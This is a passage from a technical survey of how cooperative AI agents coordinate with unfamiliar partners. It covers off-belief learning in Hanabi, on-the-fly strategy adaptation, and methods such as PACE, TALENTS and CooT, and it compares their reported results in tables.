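Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code. In ten training runs, some learned "on means cat" and others "on means dog", so pairs from different runs earned either 10 or −10. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn 0 on average, so he opts out for 0.5. Alice expects him to opt out, so she values using the light at 0.5, ending the game at 1, and removing the barrier at 10 − 5 = 5. She therefore removes the barrier in every run.

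The distinction between past and future actions changes what Alice does. If she instead learned the best response to a random partner, she would expect Bob to act randomly even after he saw the pet, so she would end the game for a reward of 1.

The Hanabi version works as follows:

1. A network called the belief model learns to predict a player's own hand from what the player has seen, assuming that the base strategy made all the past moves.
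2. At each turn in training, the program samples a possible hand from this model and substitutes it for the real one.
3. It simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply in this imagined game, with both following the strategy under training.
4. It updates the estimated value of the action from the imagined result.

A secret code would help a player guess the real hand, but the imagined hand does not depend on the code, so training never rewards using the code.

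The result is a level 1 agent. Level 2 uses level 1 as its base strategy, and so on. If a partner skips a move that looks good, a level 2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues prove that each base strategy leads to a single result once a setting for randomness is fixed, so separate runs should in principle agree. The proof covers only turn-based games.

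They tested the agents with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. Rank bot and colour bot communicate mainly through rank hints and colour hints, respectively. Clone bot imitates human games from an online platform. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Agent | Own copy | Separate run, same method | Rank bot | Colour bot | Clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
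| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Rank bot is one of the five other-play agents, which explains other-play's high score with it. Off-belief agents did far better than other-play agents with colour bot and clone bot, but even the level 4 agent scored about seven points lower with clone bot than with a copy of itself.

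The higher levels do use conventions, but they build them up in a predictable order. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) measures how much play relies on more than the literal content of past actions, and reports a value about fourteen times as large at level 5 as at level 1.

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identifies a weakness in the training. The belief model learns from games played by the base strategy but is then used on games played by the new agent, which reach different situations. The finished agent faces a similar problem when it plays with an unfamiliar partner.

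Their off-team variants add games with other strategies to the training data, but still interpret past actions as if they came from the base strategy. In a harder version of Hanabi with two lives and no check on impossible hands, the original belief model's share of valid samples fell to 83%, while the off-team version's stayed above 99.5%. This is evidence that the off-team belief model is better, but that does not by itself guarantee higher scores with unfamiliar partners.

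### Adapting to partners trained by other methods

Agents that avoid arbitrary conventions might at least be a good starting point for learning a partner's conventions. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*. They measured *adaptation regret*, the total number of points by which a learner falls short of a perfect 25 in each game. A learner that averages 15 points over its first 100 games therefore has a regret of 1,000. Because this measure combines the learner's initial score with its speed of improvement, they also report scores at several points during adaptation.

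They compared an off-belief agent with agents trained by two ordinary methods, each with and without other-play. In *independent Q-learning*, each player learns the value of its own actions and treats the other player as part of the environment. In *value decomposition*, the players learn a team value that is the sum of their separate values. Each learner then continued training with five fixed partners, one at a time. They assembled three sets of partners. Every partner scored well with some teammate, but the sets differed in how badly their members played with each other.

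The off-belief agent did well with other off-belief agents but poorly with partners that used the two ordinary methods. Nekoei and colleagues say that the learners needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained differently, although in their conclusion they claim only that no method adapted well in fewer than thousands. The test proposed in the Hanabi benchmark allows ten games.

With the most diverse set of partners, the off-belief agent and the independent Q-learner started with about the same score. The Q-learner was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, but the off-belief agent overtook it after about 200,000. With the other two sets, the off-belief agent started much lower. Both ordinary methods also performed better without other-play. A good score with agents of the same kind therefore did not predict fast adaptation to others.

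Several training settings affected the speed of adaptation:

- The original setup ran 80 threads with 80 games each. Reducing these numbers to about 20 helped, since the program then updated the strategy more often per move played. Reducing them to 5 or 10 hurt, possibly because the stored games became too similar.
- When the Q-learner adapted to an off-belief partner, storing about 50,000 past games worked better than storing 100,000. In the reverse pairing, the smallest store they tried gave the most perfect games.
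- A learning rate of 0.0001 worked better than the original 0.0000625, while much higher rates could slow adaptation.
- The Q-learner did better with smaller batches of training data, and the off-belief agent did best with batches of about 256.

Even with the best settings, the agents needed far more than a few games to adapt. But they adapted by ordinary retraining, and none had been rewarded for adapting quickly during their original training. The experiment shows how slow retraining is, but gives little evidence about how fast an agent designed to adapt could be.

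### On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation

An agent that already has a suitable strategy in its library only needs to select it, which takes much less data than learning a new one. On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation, the method of Zand and colleagues, makes this selection during play. In Hanabi it has to deal with two unknowns at once, because the partner's actions depend on its strategy and on the agent's own cards, which only the partner can see. The method uses a version of *Gibbs sampling*, which guesses one unknown while holding the other fixed, then does the reverse. On each of its turns, the agent goes through five steps:

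1. It draws a guess at its own hand, favouring hands that would make the partner's last action likely under its current estimate of the partner's strategy.
2. It removes any strategy from the library that would almost never have taken that action.
3. It treats the guessed hand as real and draws one of the remaining strategies, favouring those most likely to have taken the action.
4. It takes as its new estimate the strategy it has drawn most often so far in the game.
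5. It plays the response that the library pairs with this strategy. Zand and colleagues use a copy of the strategy itself.

Suppose the partner hints at a card that has an even chance of being playable. The library contains a "play" strategy, which gives this hint with probability 0.8 if the card is playable and 0.1 if not, and a "keep" strategy, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. If the agent currently believes in "play", it guesses with probability 0.8/0.9, or 89%, that the card is playable. Given that guess, it draws "play" with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Averaged over both possible guesses, it draws "play" 73% of the time.

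An agent that starts by believing in "keep" draws "play" only 31% of the time after the same hint. Exact Bayesian inference gives 53% in both cases, so a single draw is biased towards what the agent already believed. Zand and colleagues use the most frequent draw because a single one is too unreliable.

In their experiments, the starting belief had little effect by the end of a game. With one partner from the library, the average Hanabi score was between 22.70 and 23.21 for all seven starting strategies.

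They first tested the method on a cooperative volleyball game, in which two players try to keep the ball in the air. Neither player can see the ball's horizontal speed while it is on their own side. The library held a scripted bot, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and an agent trained by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best performers. Without adaptation, the two trained agents made 13 to 15 passes per game with each other, compared with about 27 and 32 with their own copies and 21 to 24 with the scripted bot. With strategy adaptation, they reached about 26 and 32 with each other.

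The library for Hanabi had seven strategies. Two came from separate runs of multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and one from Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning. The other four were hand-written bots called Holmesbot, Valuebot, Iggi and Piers. In a second experiment, Zand and colleagues removed the partner's strategy from the library.

### Results after zero, one and four games

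They then let the agent play repeatedly with a partner whose strategy was not in the library. The agent used the method until a game ended with a positive score, meaning the team had not lost all three lives. It then kept the strategy it was using at the end of that game for every later game.

The scores for *k* = 0 match those from single games, so *k* appears to count earlier games with the same partner. The last column gives the score the agent would get if it knew from the start which remaining library strategy worked best.

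| Partner | Partner in library, single game | Outside library, *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | Best remaining strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, run 1 | 22.96 | 10.44 | 12.84 | 14.52 | 16.41 |
| MAPPO, run 2 | 21.74 | 11.90 | 13.76 | 14.86 | 15.66 |
| Holmesbot | 13.79 | 13.31 | 16.45 | 17.33 | 17.49 |
| Iggi | 16.09 | 10.03 | 10.76 | 11.05 | 13.24 |
| Piers | 16.35 | 9.92 | 10.86 | 11.43 | 12.75 |
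| Rainbow | 19.98 | 11.36 | 13.45 | 14.21 | 16.30 |
| Valuebot | 16.10 | 14.28 | 16.72 | 17.24 | 17.44 |

Averaged over the seven partners, the agent's score when the partner is outside the library rises from 11.6 at *k* = 0 to 13.5 at *k* = 1 and 14.4 at *k* = 4. The best remaining strategies average 15.6. Without adaptation, the library strategies average 5.8 with these partners, so the agent gains more within the first game than in the next four.

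The freezing rule explains much of the pattern. It discards strategies that led to a score of zero, which produces an early gain. But the agent freezes its strategy after scoring 5 points just as it does after scoring 20, and it never checks whether another strategy would do better. After four games with Iggi, it still scores more than two points below the best available choice.

Responding to a partner with a copy of its own strategy can score lower than responding with a different strategy. Two Holmesbots score 15.76 together, while Holmesbot and Valuebot score about 17.5. The agent therefore did better after four games without Holmesbot in its library than in a single game with it.

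The partners outside the library also resembled agents in it. Holmesbot and Valuebot play in similar ways, as do Iggi and Piers, and each MAPPO agent's sibling stayed in the library. A partner unlike any in the library would be a harder test.

### What each side objects to

Zero-shot methods assume a narrow range of partners, and Zand and colleagues also object that a fixed strategy can't improve over repeated games. Nekoei and colleagues add that it may be unreasonable, at least in Hanabi, to expect one strategy to suit every expert partner. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike their agents, adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* explains that an off-belief agent would discard a convention formed during play because it interprets the history as if its partner had acted randomly.

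In defence, the same paper argues that it is better to miss chances to coordinate than to rely on a convention the partner may not share, because wrongly assuming a shared convention can be catastrophic. As at the one-lane bridge, the better choice depends on how many meetings remain. Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game *n* times, Alice keeps the same code, and Bob learns it from the first result. Using the light then earns 10(*n* − 1) on average and removing the barrier earns 5*n*, so the light is better if they play at least three games.

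Nekoei and colleagues object that On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation needs a pool of trained strategies, including one similar to the partner's. Zand and colleagues concede that the method will do badly if nothing in the library is compatible with the partner. For the first MAPPO agent, the average score was 22.96 when its strategy was in the library and 10.44 when it was not. Zand and colleagues reply that a more diverse library would reduce the problem, and that it could include agents trained with other-play or off-belief learning. They did not test such a library, but this seems a sensible way to combine the two approaches, since a grounded strategy could serve as a fallback.

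Zand and colleagues also compared their method with a single agent trained to play with all seven strategies. The single agent averaged 6.03 with the second MAPPO agent and 4.28 with Rainbow, while their method scored 11.90 and 11.36, even though its library did not include those partners. They say they did not investigate the single agent in detail, so better training might narrow the gap.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

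*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) makes it easier to avoid arbitrary conventions by learning symmetries instead of requiring someone to supply them. Agents trained with eleven learned symmetries averaged 23.59 in Hanabi when those symmetries relabelled their partners. This is a score on the training objective, so it does not measure play with strangers.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) finds that a standard training method can work without being given the game's symmetries. Agents get a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training, and afterwards they always take their most probable action.

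Their example is a game with three actions. Two players earn 2 each if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, both earn 1. With a small bonus, some training runs settle on the first action and others on the second, so agents from different runs can fail to coordinate. When the bonus is above a threshold, every run settles on the third action. Forkel and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for an idealised form of training in any cooperative game of this general kind.

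In Hanabi, a bonus weight of 0.05 made cross-play scores almost equal to self-play scores, and this reportedly beat all the earlier specialised methods. The result comes from pairing agents from separate runs of the same method, so it doesn't show how they would play with partners trained differently. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree led to extremely poor play.

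Language models may work better with unfamiliar partners than earlier Hanabi agents did. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) placed one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams of o4-mini. Playing only with its own copies, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, although the paper calls this evidence preliminary. One possible reason is that both models learned from similar human writing.

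Other language models still failed to coordinate because they chose different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested several on the cat-and-dog game, where mixed pairs scored well below the 5 points they could have got safely. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called this the natural convention. Stronger models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the barrier, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2. On a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures again came from mismatched conventions, such as different rules about whether a player should expect to play every hinted card.

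Adding an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models consistently remove the barrier. But in games that gave them time to form a convention, they kept choosing the safe option instead. The paper leaves adaptation to a partner over repeated games to future work.

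## Simulated experiments on agents trained to adapt

Nekoei and colleagues retrained Hanabi agents that had not been prepared to adapt quickly. Other researchers have built agents specifically to do this, with methods that differ in what the agent learns before it meets its partner and in how much it has to change afterwards.

### Choosing a group's convention during training

Lerer and Peysakhovich use a few observations of a group to prepare an agent before it joins. Their method, *observationally augmented self-play*, trains the agent in a simulator with copies of itself and also rewards it for choosing the actions that the group's members chose. Each simulated player *i* maximises

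Jᵢ(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*),

where Jᵢ is the player's expected reward in the game, the sum runs over the observed situations *s* and actions *a*, and λ is the weight of the observations. Lerer and Peysakhovich set λ to 1.

A few observations can't teach an agent to drive, but they can make training more likely to reach a particular convention among those it might have reached anyway. Suppose five drivers each score a point for every other driver on the same side of the road. They take turns to move to the side where they would score more, and stay put in a tie. All five end up on whichever side starts with at least three drivers, so with random starts they settle on the right half the time. If one driver starts on the right to match an observation of the real group, while the others still start at random, they settle on the right 69% of the time. Two such observations raise this to 88%,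 and three make it certain.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for two-player games in which repeated best responses always settle. They assume that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does not move further away from it. Under this assumption, starting from the observed actions never removes a starting point that would have led to the group's convention, and at least one possible observation adds a new one.

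The proof covers observations that affect only the starting point of training. If one of the five drivers had to stay on the right throughout training, four drivers on the left and one on the right would become a stable outcome, though it isn't one in the real game. The experiments carry the same risk because they keep the weight λ constant during training. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw no sign of the problem, but suggest gradually reducing the weight to rule it out.

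In the traffic game, the 20 actions that steered training to the correct side of the road were too few to learn driving by imitation alone. In the speaker-listener game, imitation was enough to train the speaker, which only has to attach one symbol to each landmark. The listener also has to learn how to move, and imitation alone failed badly with fewer than 1,024 observations. With self-play added, the listener scored high with relatively few observations.

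Observations can also lead training to a convention that self-play would not find. In a third game, two players move around a grid and can collect plants for 1 point each. If both step on a stag at the same time, they get 5 points each, but a player who reaches it alone gets nothing. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because the players rarely reach the stag together early in training.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained partners to hunt the stag by giving them no reward for plants and a small reward for reaching the stag alone. New agents given a moderate number of observations of these partners often learned to hunt under the original rewards. They then received more reward than pairs trained together without observations.

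The agent does no further learning after it joins the group. In the traffic experiment, it received the few observations first and then trained on 800,000 simulated games. Joining a group with a different convention would require another training run. The method also assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the group has already settled on an equilibrium.

It is often easier to record what someone did than everything they saw when they did it. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, therefore add *unpaired* data, which are actions or messages without the situations that led to them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the group's real outputs from those of the agent in training, while the agent learns to fool it. The agent minimises

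L = L_self-play + λ₀ L_paired + λ₁ L_unpaired.

The first term is low when the agent plays well with its copy. The second is low when the agent takes the same actions as those observed in the same situations. The third is low when the discriminator classifies the agent's outputs as the group's.

Unpaired data help by ruling out strategies that use actions in the wrong proportions. For example, ten equally likely situations with two possible actions allow 1,024 deterministic strategies. If the group uses each action half the time, 252 strategies remain. If it uses one action 90% of the time, only ten remain. The agent still needs some paired examples to find out which of the ten is right.

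Tucker and colleagues tested this with a speaker that sees an actor's position and guides it to a target by sending a message of 128 numbers at each step. They trained new speakers and actors with up to six paired examples and 4,096 unpaired messages, then had each play with a member of the original pair. With zero or one paired example, the discriminator could not determine which message belonged to which situation. With two to four, the method did significantly better than observationally augmented self-play or imitation alone. Across three kinds of task, it at some point matched the other methods' performance with half as many paired examples.

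The method used 4,096 unpaired messages in addition to the two examples, so it suits cases where unpaired observations are very easy to collect. These observations must also be representative. Early in development, the discriminator sometimes led agents to use too few actions. These agents fooled the discriminator but scored worse in self-play, so developers can use self-play scores to detect the problem.

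### Separating the rules from the partner

A driver who moves to a country with left-hand traffic doesn't have to learn again how to steer. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, build this distinction into the agent's network. A *task module* g, shared across all partners, learns what the rules require. A separate *partner module* hᵢ learns the conventions of partner *i*. The agent multiplies their outputs to get its strategy with that partner:

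πᵢ(*a* | *s*) ∝ g(*a* | *s*) · hᵢ(*a* | *z*),

where *z* is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on.

Without further guidance, the two modules could divide the work in any number of ways. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss for each situation,

D(*s*) = Σₐ | g(*a* | *s*) − (1/*n*) Σᵢ πᵢ(*a* | *s*) |,

which pushes the task module towards the agent's average behaviour with its *n* training partners. If an action works with every partner, it probably follows from the rules, and the task module gives it a high probability. If different partners call for different actions, the task module spreads its probability over them and leaves the choice to the partner module.

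One task has eight levers, and both players score if they pull the same good one. Suppose that only lever 1 is good in one situation, while levers 2 and 6 are both good in another. If the training partners are evenly split between levers 2 and 6, the task module learns to give each a probability of 0.5. With a new partner, the agent's module for that partner is still blank, but the agent matches the partner's choice immediately in the first situation and about half the time in the second. An agent learning from scratch would at first match one time in eight in either situation.

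To adapt to a new partner, the agent combines its already trained task module with a blank partner module and trains both on games with that partner.

Shih and colleagues compared the method with three others: a single network for all partners, a version with separate modules but no penalty, and first-order MAML, which looks for starting weights that improve a lot with a little more training. Besides the levers, they used a task in which one player must show the other where to place a block, and a small version of Hanabi with one colour and a maximum score of 5.

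The new partners were scripted or came from separate self-play runs. In the lever task, for example, each scripted partner always chose the same good lever in a given situation. In Hanabi, the researchers trained the agent with four partners and tested it with four others.

The version with the penalty generally learned fastest, which is good evidence that separating rules from conventions speeds up retraining. But the results are learning curves, and each new partner still required ordinary reinforcement learning, so they don't establish that an agent can adapt within a few games.

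The separation also helps when familiar partners face a new task. The agent learned the new task with half of its partners, keeping their modules fixed, then combined the new task module with the other partners' modules. It coordinated better with those other partners on the first attempt than the modular network without the penalty did.

This relies on partners keeping their conventions when the task changes. To check whether people do so, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs play a four-lever version together. When the task changed but a situation kept its two good levers, 22 pairs chose the same lever on their first try. In a situation with two new good levers, only 11 pairs did.

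Their mathematical model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choices in others. This is false for many conventions. For example, a driver who keeps right on one road will almost certainly keep right on the next, and an agent that adapts quickly should use this.

### Rewarding moves that identify the partner

Sometimes an agent can learn its partner's strategy only by looking for it. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a version of Overcooked where this is the case. A counter separates the agent, which prepares dishes, from a partner who delivers them. Each partner prefers one of nine recipes and ignores ingredients and dishes that don't fit it. A wall also divides the kitchen into an upper and a lower room, and each cook can see only the room it is in.

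The agent plays five games with each partner, each lasting a few dozen steps. It can learn what the partner likes by walking around the wall to look, but this earns no immediate reward. An agent trained only on the game's rewards soon stops making this trip, before it has learned to use what it could see.

Their method, called PACE, pays the agent for finding out who its partner is. Training works as follows:

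1. An encoder turns everything the agent has seen and done with the current partner, across all games so far, into a fixed-length summary.
2. A second network, the identifier, uses the summary to assign a probability to each partner in the training population. It minimises −log *q*(*i* | C), where *q* is the probability it assigns to the actual partner *i* and C is the history.
3. The agent receives the game's reward plus *c* · *q*(*i* | C) at each step.
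4. The weight *c* falls gradually to zero, so by the end of training only the game's rewards count.

Guessing blindly among 18 training partners adds about 0.06*c* per step, while recognizing the partner with near certainty adds almost *c*. The agent therefore has a reason to visit the lower room long before it can use the information to make dishes successfully.

With a new partner, the agent no longer uses the identifier or its reward. The weights stay fixed, and only the summary changes. Because training maximises the total reward over all the games with a partner, the agent can learn to give up some reward early for more later.

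Ma and colleagues compared PACE with five other methods in three games. One method was a recurrent network that remembered earlier games but had no special training signal. The other four also modelled the partner in some way, but weren't rewarded for seeking information. The last column gives the score of an agent designed for each partner in advance.

| Game and measure | Games per partner | PACE | Best other method | Designed for the partner |
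|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, success rate | 5 | 0.553 | 0.111 | 1.0 |
| Three-card poker, reward per game | 100 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.077 |
| Chasing prey, reward per game | 5 | −3.93 | −4.34 | −2.82 |

In Overcooked, the other methods had success rates of around 0.1, close to what a static generalist would get by making the same dish for everyone if the partners' tastes were evenly spread over the nine recipes. Removing the exploration reward but keeping the identifier cut PACE's success rate from 0.553 to 0.173, and removing both cut it to 0.143. Learning to recognise partners therefore helped little unless the agent also went to look at them.

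In the poker game, a player sees the opponent's card only if neither player folds. This happened in about 64% of PACE's first ten games, which cost it some money early on. Another method stayed at about 60% throughout and earned less overall.

The Overcooked test partners were new, but their recipes came from the same nine as in training. They otherwise differed in how they walked around the kitchen and how often they acted at random. The result is mainly evidence that an agent can quickly recognise a familiar preference. The chasing game was a harder test because the prey followed routes that no prey had followed in training. PACE still closed about 42% of the performance gap between the recurrent network and the agent designed for each partner, compared with 20% for the next best method.

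In another Overcooked test, Ma and colleagues replaced the partner after five of ten games without telling the agent. A separate rule cleared the agent's history when its rewards suggested a change of partner. PACE's success rate was 0.435, against 0.120 for the recurrent network. This is a modest loss, but the agent has to start learning again from scratch, and the rule can detect a change only once it affects the score.

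### Tracking a partner who changes

TALENTS, the method introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), prepares in three stages and then updates its estimate of the partner after every action.

First, a *variational autoencoder* learns to compress strategies. Its encoder turns a stretch of one player's recorded play into a short list of numbers *z*. Its decoder then predicts the player's next H actions from *z* and the current observation *o*. Training maximises

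E[log *p*(next H actions | *z*, *o*)] − β D_KL(*q*(*z* | past play) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the values of *z* close to a standard distribution, which makes it possible to generate new partners by drawing a *z* and letting the decoder act.

Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the values of *z* into clusters, each representing a type of partner. Finally, the agent trains with generated partners from every cluster. It is given each partner's cluster and learns, for each cluster, how much more or less to favour each of its own actions.

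When it meets a stranger, the agent has to estimate the cluster. It starts with equal weights on all K clusters and has each one predict the partner's next action. Once the partner has acted, the agent updates the weight *w* of each cluster in two steps:

*w̃* ∝ *w* · *p*(*a*)^η, then *w* ← (1 − α) *w̃* + α/K.

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's actual action, η is a learning rate, and α is the share of the total weight that the agent redistributes equally. The agent then plays its learned response to the cluster with the highest weight.

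With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule with equal priors, which adapts slowly when a partner changes. Take the earlier driving example, where type A goes left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.2. After 20 lefts in a row, it takes 15 consecutive rights to make B the more likely type. With α = 0.05, B's weight never drops below 2.5%, and two rights are enough. But noise also misleads the agent more easily. A single stray right from a driver who is still type A lowers the weight on A from 97% to 78%.

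This update rule is known as *fixed share*, and it comes with a guarantee. Suppose that someone who knew the partner's actions in advance chose the best cluster for each part of the game, dividing it into *m* parts. Over T steps, the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of this ideal sequence by an amount of order

√(T(*m* ln K + *m* ln(T/*m*))).

The average excess per step therefore shrinks as the game gets longer, provided the partner doesn't change too often. The paper concludes that against a partner with a new strategy, the agent would do no worse than if it played the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. But the bound covers only predictions of the partner's actions. Even a small difference between two strategies can require a different response, and a partner may react to what the agent does.

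The experiments used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. TALENTS played with 12 held-out partners, each trained to favour certain behaviours. The two baselines were a single best response to the training population and GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into clusters. The scores below are averages over three training populations built by different methods.

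| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

TALENTS did best in three layouts but lost to the single best response in Forced Coordination. In that layout, a cook can achieve little with an incompetent partner, and the decoder generates many incompetent partners. The suggested explanation is that the agent earned too few rewards in training to learn the task properly. The training procedure made this worse by more often selecting partners with whom the agent scored badly.

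The margin also depended on the training population. When the agents trained with partners of the same kind as the 12 test partners, TALENTS scored 648 in the ring and the single best response scored 640. Although TALENTS adapts during play, it still did better in the open kitchen when its training partners resembled the test partners, scoring 842 with that population and about 716 on average with the other two.

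A further test replaced the partner halfway through a game. The full method kept up, while a version without weight sharing failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the tracking rule, because the two versions were otherwise the same. (TALENTS also scored higher than both baselines in a trial with people.)

A list of types can also include descriptions in words. In *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), a language model sorted Overcooked partners into five types, using a summary of each partner's early play and similar recorded examples. It was 77% to 96% accurate across three layouts, but the agent that used it scored higher than an agent with a simple statistical classifier in only one layout.

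### Reading past games as context

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability to adapt to partners. Its agent, the Coordination Transformer (CooT), takes records of earlier games with a partner as input and predicts what would work best with that partner now.

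They first create partners with different hidden preferences, such as a liking for picking up onions or delivering soup. With each partner they also train a second agent that learns the best response to it. They then record games between the two. CooT receives a set of these games, C, and a situation *s* from the same pairing. It learns to predict the action *â* that the best-response agent would take, by minimising

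L = −log *p*(*â* | *s*, C).

When CooT plays with a new partner, it adds each finished game to its context and keeps its weights fixed. It therefore doesn't need a list of partner types or an explicit estimate of the partner's type.

Wang and colleagues tested it in Overcooked with 10 held-out partners per layout, or 15 when there were several recipes. They compared it with *behaviour cloning*, which imitates good play without looking at the partner's history, and with HSP and MEP, two methods that train one agent on a diverse population. They also tested versions of HSP and MEP with extra rewards for intermediate steps. Each score is an average over 50 games per partner, and one soup is worth 20 points.

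| Layout | CooT | Behaviour cloning | HSP | HSP, extra rewards | MEP, extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 41.1 | 28.6 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 36.4 |
| Ring, several recipes | 49.4 | 24.2 | 16.4 | 32.2 | 16.0 |
| Forced Coordination | 58.4 | 38.2 | 52.9 | 61.4 | 38.8 |
| Forced Coordination, several recipes | 49.3 | 27.1 | 32.0 | 44.4 | 22.8 |

CooT had the highest score in three of these four layouts, but in all four it earned only about 50% to 60% of what each partner's own best-response agent earned. CooT and behaviour cloning both learn by imitation, so the gap between their scores gives a rough idea of how much the record of past games adds.

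The 50-game averages don't show how fast CooT adapts, because they include many games played after it has seen a lot of its partner. In a separate analysis, its scores rose steadily over the first ten games. The gains were small in layouts where the cooks can work mostly independently, as one would expect if CooT was learning about its partner and not just getting better at the game.

In the ring, shuffling the individual steps of the recorded training games lowered CooT's score from 37.8 to 33.9, while shuffling longer chunks raised it slightly to 39.7. CooT apparently uses the timing of a partner's actions as well as their frequency.

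CooT's training, unlike PACE's, doesn't reward the agent for seeking information about its partner. CooT imitates best-response agents that have already trained with their partners and have nothing left to find out, so their games contain no deliberate probing. CooT can learn from whatever a partner happens to reveal, but it might do badly in a kitchen like the one Ma and colleagues designed, where a partner's preference stays hidden until the agent walks round the wall.

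The version of *CooT* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 adds a simulated football game. It reports that CooT also outperformed agents that keep training with the new partner and agents trained by *meta-reinforcement learning*, which rewards learning quickly across many tasks. It also reports that CooT remained stable when partners changed suddenly.

### Costs and assumptions

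The methods that retrain for each partner or group need less preparation than the others, which need a great deal but can then interact with many strangers with little further work.

| Method | Required beforehand | Required from the new partner or group | Work for each new partner or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observationally augmented self-play | accurate simulator | 20 observed actions in the traffic game | full training run |
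| Adversarially guided self-play | accurate simulator | a few paired examples and thousands of unpaired outputs | full training run |
| Separate task and partner modules | several training partners | games to train on | further training from a head start |
| PACE | labelled training partners | 5 games in Overcooked, 100 in poker | update of a summary |
| TALENTS | recorded games from a population | visible actions within a game | update of K weights |
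| CooT | training partners, each with a best-response agent | about ten games for the gains measured | processing a long record at each step |

A full training run may be acceptable for an agent that will join one group and stay there, but a household robot that meets a new visitor every day needs a method that adapts during the visit. PACE trained for 30 million steps in Overcooked, and its training runs took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. TALENTS took four to six hours to train the autoencoder and about 24 hours to train the agent, plus the time to train the population, on a server with five graphics cards, each more powerful than the one used for PACE.

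CooT needs a separate best-response agent for every training partner, so producing its data takes a lot of computation, but it can then learn from examples of good play instead of by trial and error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer also takes more computation to run than simpler networks, but consider it practical for games of this size.

TALENTS compares its predictions with the partner's actual actions, so it needs access to those actions. PACE's agent learns only from its own observations and can deal with a partner who is often out of sight. But training PACE requires knowing which partner is which, and its identification reward gives equal weight to every difference between partners. If two partners called for exactly the same response, the agent would still receive extra reward for telling them apart until that reward faded out.

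The published scores can't be used to rank PACE, TALENTS and CooT. For example, CooT scored 41 points in its ring kitchen and TALENTS scored 604 in its own, but they used different versions of Overcooked.

In the tests with a sudden change, the experimenters replaced the partner at a time they had chosen, but a real partner may change in response to the agent. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that CooT doesn't model this mutual adaptation. Fixed share doesn't solve the problem either, because its update rule wouldn't stop two drivers from swapping sides indefinitely.

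## Ways to build a diverse population of partners

PACE, TALENTS and CooT all need a supply of training partners. Researchers usually build the population first and train the agent afterwards. In the first stage they produce K partner strategies π₁, …, π_K. In the second they freeze these partners and train one agent, with strategy π, to maximise its average score with them:

(1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ),

where J(π, πₖ) is the expected shared reward when the agent plays with partner *k*.

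The agent isn't told which partner it has. If its network can remember the play so far, training encourages it to infer the partner from its past moves, because this helps predict which response will be rewarded. An agent that solved the training problem perfectly would act like Albrecht and colleagues' Bayesian planner with K equally likely types, even though it keeps no list of types.

In practice, training often falls short of this. The recurrent network that Ma and colleagues compared with PACE also had a memory, but it rarely learned to go and look at its partner. If the program clears the memory after every game, the agent can learn to adapt within a game but not across games.

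Memory also helps only with differences that exist among the training partners. A driver trained only with partners who keep left has no reason to watch which side a stranger drives on.

### Keeping earlier versions of self-play agents

*Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, builds its population from ordinary self-play. The researchers trained 32 agents that differed only in their random starting weights, and saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. This gave 96 partners from 32 training runs. Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the saved versions of each agent differ in skill.

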